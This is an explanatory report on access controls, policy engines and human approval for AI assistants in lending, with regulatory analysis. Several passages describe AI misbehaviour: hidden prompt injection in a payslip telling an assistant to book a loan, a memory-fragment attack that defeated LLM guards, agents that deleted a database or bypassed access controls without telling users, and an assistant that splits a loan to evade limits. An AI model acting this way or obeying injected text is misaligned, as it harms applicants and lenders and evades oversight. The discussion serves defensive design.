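# Policy engines, access controls and human approval for generative AI assistants in regulated finance

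## How generative assistants fit into lending work

A generative assistant is a language-model system that answers questions, drafts documents and, in many newer products, requests actions in other software. Lenders and other regulated financial firms use them to search internal policies, summarise customer files and prepare letters. An assistant connected to the software that holds customer accounts can also trigger a payment or change the terms of a loan. An employee can correct a poor draft in a few minutes, but a loan booked in error creates a debt that someone has to reverse, and a refusal sent in error can breach the law.

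Firms therefore try to separate drafting from acting. Access controls limit which programs and records the assistant can reach. A policy engine, which is separate software, applies the firm's written rules to each action the assistant requests. Human approval holds certain actions until an authorised employee has reviewed them.

Many financial firms are already trying agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue a goal through several steps and call other software. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) covers 352 financial firms surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 52% were at least piloting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% further along. The figure for generative AI of any kind was 71%. For credit risk and underwriting it was 54%, but that counts every type of AI, including the statistical scoring models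 that long predate chatbots, so we can't tell from it how many lenders have put a language model into the loan process. Firms volunteered and rated themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. Agentic adoption was 45% among the traditional institutions in the sample, which is probably the better guide for a bank.

### A fictional loan

An applicant earns $5,000 a month and pays $1,450 a month on other debts. The applicant asks a lender for $18,000 at 12% annual interest, repaid over 60 months. For a loan with equal instalments,

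monthly payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and n the number of payments. With P = 18,000, r = 0.01 and n = 60, the payment comes to about $400. The lender adds this to the applicant's other debt payments and divides by monthly income to get the debt-to-income ratio: (1,450 + 400) ÷ 5,000, or 37.0%. The lender caps the ratio at 40%, so the loan passes. A loan of $30,000 on the same terms would cost about $667 a month and bring the ratio to 42.3%, which is over the cap.

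One loan officer works with the assistant and prepares the file. A second officer may approve loans of up to $25,000, the authority limit for that role.

The $30,000 request breaks both rules, which are independent of each other. If the applicant earned $6,000 a month, the ratio on $30,000 would fall to 35.3%, within the cap, but the second officer still could not approve it. A request for exactly $25,000 from the original applicant would be within the officer's authority, but the ratio would be 40.1%, which exceeds the cap. Real underwriting also weighs credit history, job stability and many other factors, which the example omits so that anyone can check the arithmetic by hand.

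### From application to disbursement

The application passes through seven stages, and the assistant can be used in each. The table shows one plausible arrangement for the fictional lender.

| Stage | What the assistant reads or drafts | What it may request | Who or what completes the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads the application; drafts a list of missing items | Opening a case file | The loan system creates the file |
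| Document checks | Reads payslips and bank statements; drafts a summary of income and debts | A missing statement from the applicant | The first officer confirms the figures |
| Scoring | Reads the finished credit score | A run of the scoring model | The scoring model computes the score |
| Underwriting | Reads the credit policy; drafts the credit memo, which sets out the case for or against the loan | A run of the affordability calculator | The calculator returns the ratio; the first officer reviews the memo |
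| Decision | Drafts a recommendation with reasons | Approval of $18,000 on stated terms | The second officer approves or refuses |
| Notice | Drafts the letter to the applicant | Sending the letter | The correspondence system sends it |
| Disbursement | Reads the approved terms; drafts a payment summary | Booking the loan and releasing the money | The loan system books the loan; the payment system pays it out |

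The early rows describe familiar uses. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists extracting data from tax forms, bank statements and payslips, spotting missing information, preparing structured case files and drafting credit memos. The paper is an overview of possible applications and includes no measurements of how well they work. It also doesn't cover the decision, the booking or the payment, where errors are hardest to reverse.

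An assistant that only reads can still change the outcome. Suppose it misreads a bank statement and records the applicant's other debts as $1,150 instead of $1,450. The ratio on the $30,000 loan then comes out at 36.3%, and even a calculator that works perfectly will show the loan inside the cap. This is why the first officer confirms the figures before any later step uses them.

The table also distinguishes the assistant from two systems that are easily confused with it. One is the credit-scoring model, a statistical model that estimates credit risk from data about the applicant. The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, mentions decision trees and neural networks as typical forms in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a consultation draft published in June 2026. Some of these models are developed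 by the bank and others are supplied by a third party. According to the draft, banks are making rapid progress with traditional AI in credit risk but are more cautious about AI in front-office functions for core financial decisions, partly because the results can be hard to explain.

A language model should not produce the score. If given the applicant's file and asked for a number, it may well return a plausible one without calculating it. Mao and colleagues favour having the language model interpret the task and select a tool, while specialised software does the computing. In the example, the assistant passes $18,000, 12% and 60 months to the affordability calculator and reports the result.

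The loan system is the database that holds the official record of the borrower, balance, rate and payment schedule. A chat message that the loan is approved does not change that record. The applicant owes the lender money only after the loan system has booked the loan and the payment system has released the funds, so the connection between the assistant and those systems is the one that needs guarding.

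### What happens in a tool call

The connection runs through tool calls. A tool call is a structured request from the assistant to another program, with the details the program needs. The sequence begins with the host application, the ordinary program that runs the language model and displays its answers. Along with the officer's message, the host application sends the model a description of each available tool: its name, its purpose and the parameters it takes. The model's output may then include a piece of text like this:

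```
{
  "tool": "book_loan",
  "applicant": "A-1042",
  "amount": 18000,
  "annual_rate": 0.12,
  "months": 60
}
```

At this point no account has changed. The host application extracts the request from the model's output, checks that the parameters have the right form, and sends it to the loan system using credentials the firm issued. The loan system returns a result, such as a new account number, which the host application adds to the model's input. The model then either writes an answer for the officer or produces another call.

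The model produces only text, and other programs act on it. The firm can put a check between the model and those programs that works the same way whatever the model has written. Checking only the form of the request is not enough, because a call to book $30,000 has the same form as the one above, with one number changed.

Tool calls also allow a firm distinction between explaining, proposing and executing. The assistant is explaining when it tells the first officer that a $30,000 loan would bring the ratio to 42.3%. This changes no record, but a wrong explanation can still mislead the officer or the applicant. A proposal is a structured record of an action the assistant recommends, such as booking an $18,000 loan at 12% over 60 months, and it has no effect until a person or system with the authority to approve it does so. Execution changes a real record or moves money.

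The lender can use separate tools for proposing and booking a loan. It gives the assistant `propose_loan`, which adds an entry to a queue, and reserves `book_loan` for a separate program that runs only after approval. If the assistant then falsely states that it has booked the loan, the loan system is unchanged.

Mao and colleagues distinguish an assistant, which mainly recommends or drafts, from an agent, which performs a sequence of actions toward an objective. By that standard, a product sold as a writing aid becomes an agent once someone connects it to `book_loan`. CNA reported in *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* that the Financial Stability Board's final guidance of 15 October 2026 calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval.

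### Why an instruction in the prompt enforces nothing

The easiest way to stop an assistant from booking loans is to tell it not to. Most assistants have a system prompt, a standing text that the firm places before every conversation. A lender can add the line "Never book a loan without approval." A manager might give a new employee the same instruction and reasonably rely on it.

The Board's draft suggested that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees", but the final version drops the idea. *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (PYMNTS, 2026) quotes the final version's warning that highly autonomous systems may act "outside intended boundaries", which could result in unauthorised or erroneous actions.

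In *From Alignment to Access Control*, IBM researcher Baracaldo (2026) calls the reliance on prompts "Pretty Please" enforcement. She distinguishes guiding a model from enforcing a policy, and sorts policies along two scales. The first, from strict to fuzzy, is how precisely the rule is defined. The second, from hard to soft, describes the mechanism behind it. A hard mechanism is deterministic, so the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer, while a soft mechanism depends on a machine-learning model and comes with no guarantee.

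Some rules can only be enforced by a soft mechanism. For example, nobody can write an exact test for whether an assistant flatters its users. But any program can check an amount against a $25,000 authority limit, so a lender that relies on a prompt to enforce that limit gives up a guarantee it could have had. Baracaldo accepts prompts as guidance. An assistant whose prompt contains the 40% cap will probably send the second officer fewer hopeless proposals. But she objects to relying on the prompt to enforce the cap.

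Prompts fail in several ways. For example, the model may misread the instruction, or it may treat a colleague's note in the case file that the application "looks fine" as the approval that the prompt requires.

An assistant may also fail to follow a clear instruction. Baracaldo describes how a coding agent deleted a production database despite being told to make no changes. She also summarises *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), in which Jha, Triedman and colleagues exposed agents to simulated faults as ordinary as a missing file. Of the runs that met such a fault, 64.7% led to dangerous actions, such as getting around access controls or probing systems without permission, and in over half of those cases the agent never told the user. Because the researchers planted the faults, the percentage does not estimate how often a lending assistant would misbehave in normal use. But missing files are common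 in loan applications, and nobody in these experiments was attacking the agent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also reported tests in 2026 in which agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

The last failure is prompt injection, in which the assistant wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction. An applicant could upload a payslip with a line of white type on a white background, invisible to the officer, stating that all checks are complete and that the assistant should book $30,000. The model receives both the lender's rule and the applicant's document as text and cannot reliably rank one above the other. Adding a second language model as a guard offers only limited protection. Baracaldo describes an attack called FragFuse, which splits a forbidden instruction into fragments and hides them among harmless entries in an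 agent's long-term memory. It defeated four agents whose access rules were written in their prompts, as well as GuardAgent, AGrail and ShieldAgent, three protective systems that themselves rely on language models.

Baracaldo's paper is a survey and an argument, and most of its evidence comes from other people's experiments, few of them in finance. The case for a hard check on rules like the authority limit doesn't depend on a precise failure rate, because the lender wants the limit to hold on every loan, including one where somebody has tampered with the payslip, and a prompt cannot guarantee that. However, a hard check also repeats the same error every time. With the debts recorded as $1,150, it would always place the $30,000 loan within the 40% cap.

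### The parts that do enforce

A policy engine is software that takes a requested action and its context, applies written rules and returns a decision such as allow, deny or escalate. For the proposal to book $18,000, the context includes the ratio of 37.0%. The engine returns "escalate", which sends the proposal to the second officer. It returns "deny" for $30,000. The engine does not hold money or change accounts. Baracaldo recommends storing the rules separately from the application, so that a lender can lower its cap from 40% to 38% by editing a rule, without changing the assistant's code.

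An enforcement point is the part of the system that every action must pass through and that carries out the policy engine's decisions. At the fictional lender, it is a gateway in front of the loan system that sends each request to the policy engine, then forwards or blocks it according to the engine's decision. If the assistant also has a password to the loan database, it can bypass the gateway and reach the records without the engine's rules being applied.

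Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to job roles and assigns those roles to users or programs, instead of giving each one permissions individually. The first officer's role allows preparing a file and submitting a proposal, and the second officer's role allows approving one. The assistant has its own role, which lets it read the case file and write to the proposal queue but not call `book_loan`. Even if the hidden line in the payslip led the model to produce a booking request, the gateway would refuse it because the assistant's role lacks that permission. However, roles alone do not separate good proposals from bad ones. The assistant may submit proposals, so RBAC allows both the $18,000 and the $30,000 proposal, and distinguishing them requires a rule about the ratio or the amount.

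## Where the law requires a person in a credit decision

At the fictional lender, a second officer approves each loan before the loan system books it. Lending law generally does not require this step for consumer loans, despite a common claim that it does. The European Union comes closest, with a general ban on significant decisions made by software alone, but the ban has exceptions. Other laws involve a person after the decision, when the applicant asks for one, and US federal law has no such rule.

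If the law requires a person to take part before a credit decision, the software must hold the application until someone has considered it. If the applicant only has a right to a review afterwards, the software may refuse the application immediately, but the lender needs a way to receive review requests and someone with the power to reverse the refusal.

Refusals attract most of these rules, so the $30,000 request is the case to follow. At a ratio of 42.3% it is over the lender's cap, so the policy engine returns "deny". That stops the booking. It does not yet refuse the applicant, who has no decision until the second officer, or some program, makes one. (The officer's $25,000 authority limit applies to approvals. Assume that the officer may refuse a loan of any size.)

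### The European ban on decisions by software alone

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal scholarship site, lists three conditions for the right to apply: there must be a decision about an individual, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects or significantly affect the person. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

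The law firm commentary *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, from Bristows, explains that the EU's highest court treats the article as a prohibition in principle. It binds the lender whether or not anyone invokes it, even though the word "right" suggests that the lender may carry on until the applicant objects.

The ban covers any automated processing, however simple, so it can apply to a policy engine that compares 42.3% with 40% without using a language model. If the lender connected the engine's "deny" directly to the correspondence system, and the refusal letter went out without anyone opening the file, software alone would have refused the applicant. A lender that installed the engine to restrain its assistant could therefore breach Article 22 by connecting it this way.

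The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions that allow a solely automated decision: explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by EU or national law. A lender would most naturally turn to the contract exception, but if its officers already decide similar applications by hand, it may struggle to show that automation is necessary for the contract and not just convenient. Consent is also difficult to rely on, because an applicant who can get the loan only by agreeing has little real choice.

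Where the lender relies on consent or contract, paragraph 3 of the same article requires it to offer at least human intervention, a chance for the applicant to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. The exception therefore allows human involvement to come after a refusal instead of before it. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards of its own.

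Sensitive data narrows the exceptions further. The GDPR's "special categories" include health, religious belief and trade-union membership, and a solely automated decision may not use them unless the applicant has explicitly consented or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. An assistant that reads three months of bank statements will probably find a union subscription or a payment to a clinic, and the lender would have to keep these entries out of the decision.

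### When a recommendation counts as the decision

Putting an officer's name on the refusal may not be enough to escape the ban. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the figure to banks. A bank refused a loan to an applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, after receiving a poor score. When OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the agency described its method only in broad terms and argued that the banks made the decisions while it only supplied information.

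The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that argument in *Case C‑634/21* (2023). It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision where the bank "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes two passages that contain most of the court's reasoning. In the first, the court notes that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases". In the second, it describes a gap in protection that would arise if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency that calculated the score would then fall outside Article 22, even though its calculation had largely settled the outcome.

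The fictional lender's second officer is in a similar position to the bank. If the officer follows the assistant's recommendation nearly every time, a court could find that the officer's part in the $30,000 refusal was a formality and that the decision was automated.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the judgment. The gap that worried the Court arose because three parties were involved, with SCHUFA and the bank as separate organisations. A lender running its own assistant is responsible for both the recommendation and the refusal, so the remaining question is whether the officer really takes part in the decision. The Court took the phrase "in almost all cases" from the German court's description of the bank's practice, and it set no percentage above which a recommendation becomes a decision.

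The percentage of recommendations an officer accepts is a poor test of whether the officer is making the decisions. Suppose the assistant recommends 200 refusals in a month and the officer agrees with 198. An officer who opened the payslips and recalculated the ratio in each file decided all 200 applications, and the assistant was right most of the time. But an officer who clicked through all 200 in half an hour would have the same agreement rate while deciding very few. A lender that wants to rely on its officer therefore needs evidence of what the officer looked at and was able to change.

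The ruling applies more directly to vendors that score applicants on their own account and send recommendations to lenders, because their position is much like SCHUFA's. A vendor that only hosts the assistant and processes data on the lender's instructions is probably in a different position, because the lender still decides how and why the software uses the data.

### A review right that survives a human decision

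Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the second Consumer Credit Directive, covers decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. It gives the applicant a right to human intervention where the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if it does not rest solely on such processing. The fictional lender uses a scoring model, an affordability calculator and a generative assistant, so the applicant refused $30,000 would have this right even if the second officer had read every document and reached the decision alone.

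Human intervention here means that the applicant can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision, put their own view to the lender, and ask it to review both the assessment and the decision. If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant without delay and, where automated processing played a part, explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the outcome. The Directive does not require a new reviewer, so the officer who refused the loan could be the one who reconsiders it.

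None of this requires approval in advance, but another paragraph of Article 18 gives the lender a strong reason to check the assessment before it lends. Suppose the assistant understates the applicant's other debts, nobody notices, and an officer with a higher authority limit approves the $30,000 loan. If the lender later finds the mistake, it may not use it as grounds to cancel the loan or change it to the borrower's detriment. The only exception is for a borrower who knowingly withheld or falsified information, and this applicant supplied an accurate bank statement.

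The Directive binds governments, and it reaches lenders through national law. Article 48 of the Directive required member states to adopt that law by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026. Several have done so:

- In Austria, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026), the new Consumer Credit Act took effect on 20 November and contains all three parts of the right.
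- Germany passed its law on 12 May 2026, and most of it applied from the same November date. Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), a German trade article, adds that lenders there may now lend only if repayment is likely. For ordinary consumer loans the earlier test was the absence of serious doubt.
- Ireland made its regulations in 2026, and they too apply from 20 November. Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026) gives the new ceiling for loans within the regime as €100,000, up from €75,000.
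- France, Slovakia and Denmark appear as fully transposed in Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation*, a tracker kept by a regulatory-information company.

Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported on 21 November that Spain's parliament had not approved the reform by the deadline. A refused applicant in Madrid is still protected by Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies directly in every member state. But a consumer generally cannot enforce the wider review right against a private lender while the directive remains untransposed. Even where the new law is in force, existing contracts generally stay under the old rules, with some exceptions for open-ended credit, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026).

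### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate consumers' creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except those used to detect financial fraud. Its duties for such systems were due to start in August 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay. The amending law, in force since July, moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, so as of December 2026 no lender owes them yet.

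Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the lender, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

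Neither article requires a person to approve each credit decision. Article 14 of the Act does generally forbid acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition in a crowd, until two people have separately confirmed it, so the lack of a similar rule for credit appears deliberate. A lender could plausibly meet the oversight duties with a human on the loop, meaning trained staff who can intervene while watching a system that acts by itself. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each refusal.

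Whether the fictional lender's assistant is high-risk depends on what it does. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, and an assistant that flags a missing payslip might qualify. But the exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated analysis of a person's economic situation. An assistant that recommends refusing an applicant $30,000 because of their debts is therefore unlikely to be exempt. If the lender takes a general-purpose assistant that was not sold for credit assessment and adapts it for that purpose, the lender also takes on the provider's duties.

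The AI Act's preamble excludes systems that only execute rules written entirely by people, so a policy engine that compares a ratio with a cap is probably not an AI system under the Act. The GDPR has no such exclusion, so an automatic refusal by the engine alone could still breach Article 22.

### The United Kingdom after the 2025 reform

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with the less strict Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. These remove the general ban for most data, so a lender may let software alone refuse the $30,000 loan, provided it gives the applicant information about the decision and lets the applicant make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

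The ban on decisions taken by software alone still applies when a significant decision rests even partly on special-category data, unless the person has explicitly consented, or a contract or law calls for the decision and a substantial public interest supports it. In the UK, the clinic payment in the bank statement therefore matters more than the size of the loan. A lender that wants to refuse automatically has to be confident that its assistant did not infer illness from the payment and rate the applicant lower as a result.

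The reform also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, a law firm's unofficial copy of the text, adds that anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The more the second officer's refusal follows from the assistant's analysis of the applicant's finances, the more the officer has to contribute for the involvement to be meaningful. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

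Oddly, a UK lender that adds a real human decision removes the applicant's statutory right to human intervention, because the UK safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions. In Austria, the same lender would still have to give the applicant a review.

### No federal approval rule in the United States

US federal law does not require a person to approve or refuse an ordinary consumer loan. The main statute is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, requires the lender to notify the applicant of its decision, generally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses the loan, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. These duties apply whether a person or a program made the decision.

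Regulation B is written on the assumption that programs will sometimes make credit decisions. It sets standards for statistical credit-scoring systems and distinguishes them from "judgmental" ones. Its official commentary explains how to state the reasons for a denial when a lender's method contains an automatic-denial factor, meaning a single fact that leads to refusal regardless of the rest of the file. The 40% cap would be such a factor. This guidance suggests that the regulator did not consider automatic refusals unlawful.

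The Fair Credit Reporting Act and the federal ability-to-repay rules for mortgages do not require a person to make the credit decision. The Act entitles the applicant to a notice when a credit report contributed to the refusal, and to dispute errors in the report, but not to a new decision by the lender's staff. The ability-to-repay rules cover most mortgages and require the lender to make a reasonable, good-faith determination that the borrower can repay. They list what the lender must consider but do not specify whether a person or a program must consider it.

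The Federal Reserve's Regulation O requires a bank's board to approve in advance loans above certain amounts to the bank's own directors, executive officers and principal shareholders. The rule is meant to stop insiders from lending to themselves on easy terms. An assistant that books loans for the public would rarely handle such a loan, but a bank should still write the rule into its policy engine, because a director can apply through the same form as anyone else.

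### What the states add

Colorado's written law goes furthest. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024, but Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay that date. If the date holds, the new law will apply if a lender refuses the $30,000 loan in January 2027, but not in December 2026.

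The law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision about lending and several other services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring or recommending. The law therefore still applies when a person makes the decision, if the assistant's recommendation helped to produce it. The law gives banks no exemption under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal financial-privacy law. Cooley's *The New Colorado AI Act* concludes that automated tools used in offering consumer loans are likely to be covered.

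The law does not cover summarising or organising documents for human review if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. It also excludes communicating a decision, so an assistant that only drafts the refusal letter should not trigger it. The affordability calculator is probably exempt as a calculator. The law does cover the recommendation to refuse, and it may well cover the policy engine too, since it applies to computation that classifies people and does not require machine learning.

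If the refused applicant asks, the lender must offer "meaningful human review" and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to change the decision. The reviewer must also consider the available primary evidence, have enough information to understand the system's output, and not default to it. For the $30,000 refusal, the reviewer would have to go back to the payslips and bank statements rather than just reread the assistant's memo.

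The law does not define commercial reasonableness, so the scope of that qualification is open to argument. A lender might contend that a full review of a $300 loan would cost more than the loan could earn, but that argument is much weaker for a $30,000 loan. The attorney general must adopt rules on the review right by 1 January 2027. Only the attorney general can enforce it, so an applicant denied a review cannot sue under this law.

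From 1 January 2027, California's privacy regulations will also apply to automated lending decisions. They let consumers opt out of technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, unless the business offers an appeal to a person who can overturn the result. The effect on consumer lenders is small because California's privacy statute exempts data that the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act covers, including most of what an applicant tells a lender. Virginia's privacy law lets consumers opt out of profiling but exempts financial institutions altogether.

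### Approval steps that come from the lender's own policy

These laws do not require most of the fictional lender's approval process. No statute sets the 40% cap or the $25,000 authority limit. Where Article 22 calls for a person, the first officer could satisfy it alone by reading the file and deciding. The lender separates preparation from approval because an officer working alone can make a mistake or approve a corrupt loan without anyone else seeing it.

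Banking law encourages lenders to set rules on who approves credit, but does not prescribe those rules. The EU's Capital Requirements Directive, for instance, requires a bank to have sound criteria for granting credit and a clearly established process for approving it, but lets the bank decide who approves what. Supervisors publish further expectations, which are not binding law. An investor that buys the lender's loans may also require a human signature in its contract with the lender.

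A lender should therefore record the source of each approval step next to the step. Suppose it wants software to approve loans under $5,000. In Ohio, the obstacle is probably its own credit policy, which its board can amend. In Vienna, the lender would also need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers approvals too because they create a contract and so have legal effects. Without this record, staff may treat an internal habit as law, or delete a step the law requires because they think it is only a habit.

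The table shows how the rules apply to a refusal of the $30,000 loan in December 2026. For any law not yet in force by then, it gives the start date.

| Jurisdiction and rule | Prior approval, review on request, or neither | What the lender owes the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | A person must take part before the decision, unless an exception applies; under the contract and consent exceptions, review on request | A real decision by an officer, or human intervention afterwards if the lender relies on contract or consent |
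| EU: Consumer Credit Directive, where national law is in force | Review on request | An explanation, a hearing of the applicant's view and a review, even if an officer took the decision |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Neither; general oversight duties from 2 December 2027 | No review under these articles |
| United Kingdom | Review on request for solely automated decisions; prior human involvement for most that use special-category data | Human intervention, if software alone refused the loan |
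| United States: federal law | Neither | Notice and reasons, but no human review |
| Colorado | Neither in December 2026; review on request from 1 January 2027, barring delay | From January, a human review where commercially reasonable |
| California | Usually neither for consumer loans | Usually nothing beyond the federal duties |

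## Deciding what the assistant may explain, propose or execute

Binding law settles only a few of a lender's choices about its assistant. US federal law, for example, requires a notice after a refusal but leaves the lender to decide whether software may send a reminder about a missing payslip. The lender therefore needs to assign a permitted level to every action the assistant could take. The four levels are explain, propose, execute and forbidden. If an action is forbidden, the assistant gets no tool for it and the enforcement point blocks any attempt.

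The assistant needs different permission levels for different tasks. A level loose enough to let it summarize payslips without an officer's approval would also let it book a $30,000 loan without approval, while a level strict enough for booking loans would require an officer to approve every payslip summary.

### Listing the actions

The list should start from the tools the assistant can call and the people who see its answers, not from the vendor's product description, which may leave out much of what the software can do. One tool often covers several actions that need separate entries. A general `send_letter` tool, for instance, can send a reminder or a refusal. If a tool accepts any database query, nobody can list everything it might do, so the lender should replace it with narrower tools. Explanations need an entry for each audience because an applicant, unlike an officer, usually can't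 check an answer against the file.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, describes a similar exercise in a framework of 4 November 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the OCC suggests stating a system's boundaries "in terms that can be tested". "Supports loan officers" is too vague to test, but a tester could check "may send the missing-document reminder to the applicant's registered address, at most twice per application" by trying to send a third reminder. The OCC also envisages an inventory that links each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions and monitoring.

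Under default deny, the assistant may do only what is on the list, even when an unlisted action would have turned out fine. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's view that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even if the action "appears reasonable". If the assistant found a way to book the $18,000 loan by itself, the lender would have a serious problem, even though the second officer would have approved the loan.

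The list also goes out of date. PYMNTS quotes a warning from the Financial Stability Board (FSB) that an agent's capabilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. The National Law Review points out that a vendor may also add AI functions to a product a bank already uses without the bank recognizing the new risk. The lender should therefore review the list whenever someone connects a tool, rewrites the system prompt or installs a vendor's update.

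### What supervisors ask firms to weigh

Six criteria are enough to sort most lending actions: harm to the customer, money at risk, reversibility, autonomy, data sensitivity and legal effect. Most have a close counterpart in the OCC framework. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the framework's seven factors as decision consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and provenance, which includes whether the bank built the system or relies on someone else's. Explainability and provenance mostly describe the assistant as a whole and rarely differ between its actions, so the lender can assess them once. Legal effect is a separate criterion because some actions, such as a refusal, move no money but still trigger legal duties.

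The OCC ties the strength of controls to the consequences of a failure, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, it says a basic rules-based agent that can start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October 2026. The FSB (2026) described the June draft as a "menu" of 12 practices that firms could apply. These included boundaries on what agents can do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a certain amount, according to Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026). The final version also has 12 practices. It links the intensity of human oversight to the materiality and risk of each use, and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability, according to InfoCom's Greek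 news report *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026). A transaction's amount can trigger human approval, but a refusal letter would need a different trigger. According to CNA, the FSB now considers more intensive oversight critical in higher-risk uses.

The FSB dropped its suggestion of treating agents as "synthetic employees" and instead warned that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. If a manager wants the loan queue cleared by Friday, an assistant might split the $30,000 request into two loans of $15,000, which an experienced officer would know not to do. Each loan would be within the second officer's $25,000 authority limit. If the calculator assessed both loans before the loan system had booked either, each would also show a ratio of only 35.7%. The lender therefore has to measure money at risk by the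 applicant's total borrowing, including pending requests.

The FSB's practices are not binding, but Mondaq's *The FSB’s Sound Practices For Responsible AI Adoption* expects them to influence supervisors. In its July response to the draft, the Global Financial Markets Association, an industry group, argued against turning the practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements (GFMA, 2026).

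The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines in November 2025 that also cover generative AI and agents. Under the proposal, a firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. Reliance is a useful addition to the six criteria because a lender may miss a bad summary once the officers who used to read bank statements have moved to other work. The authority's guidelines are not law, but it can consider a firm's compliance with them when it assesses the firm's risk.

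The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms, not consumer lenders. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human validation, or beyond what the user intended and authorised. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but the report creates no new requirements.

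The European Banking Authority (EBA) has not published a comparable list for agents. In November 2025 it compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law, found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines. A bank in Vienna therefore has to work out what an agent may do from the AI Act, the GDPR and the existing rules on granting credit.

### The OCC's four tiers

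The OCC framework comes closest to sorting actions by level. Its official title is *Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework*, because the OCC has adopted the Trump administration's term for AI. It has 16 components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. In plain terms, an examiner might ask:

- what the system may do;
- how much harm a mistake could cause;
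- which safeguards limit it;
- who answers for it;
- how the bank would recover from a failure;
- how the bank knows that its controls still work.

The framework also sets out four illustrative risk tiers, which Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) reproduces. The table below condenses them.

| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1, critical | Acts directly with full or partial autonomy; hard or impossible to reverse; high impact | Autonomous payments; real-time credit decisions; releasing fraud holds |
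| 2, high | Acts directly or carries heavy weight in a decision; human on the loop | AI-assisted underwriting; messages that an agent initiates to customers |
| 3, moderate | Supports decisions; mandatory human in the loop; reversible | Summarising documents for credit memos; assisted research |
| 4, low | No customer or financial data; no direct action; full human control | Internal productivity tools; general staff questions |

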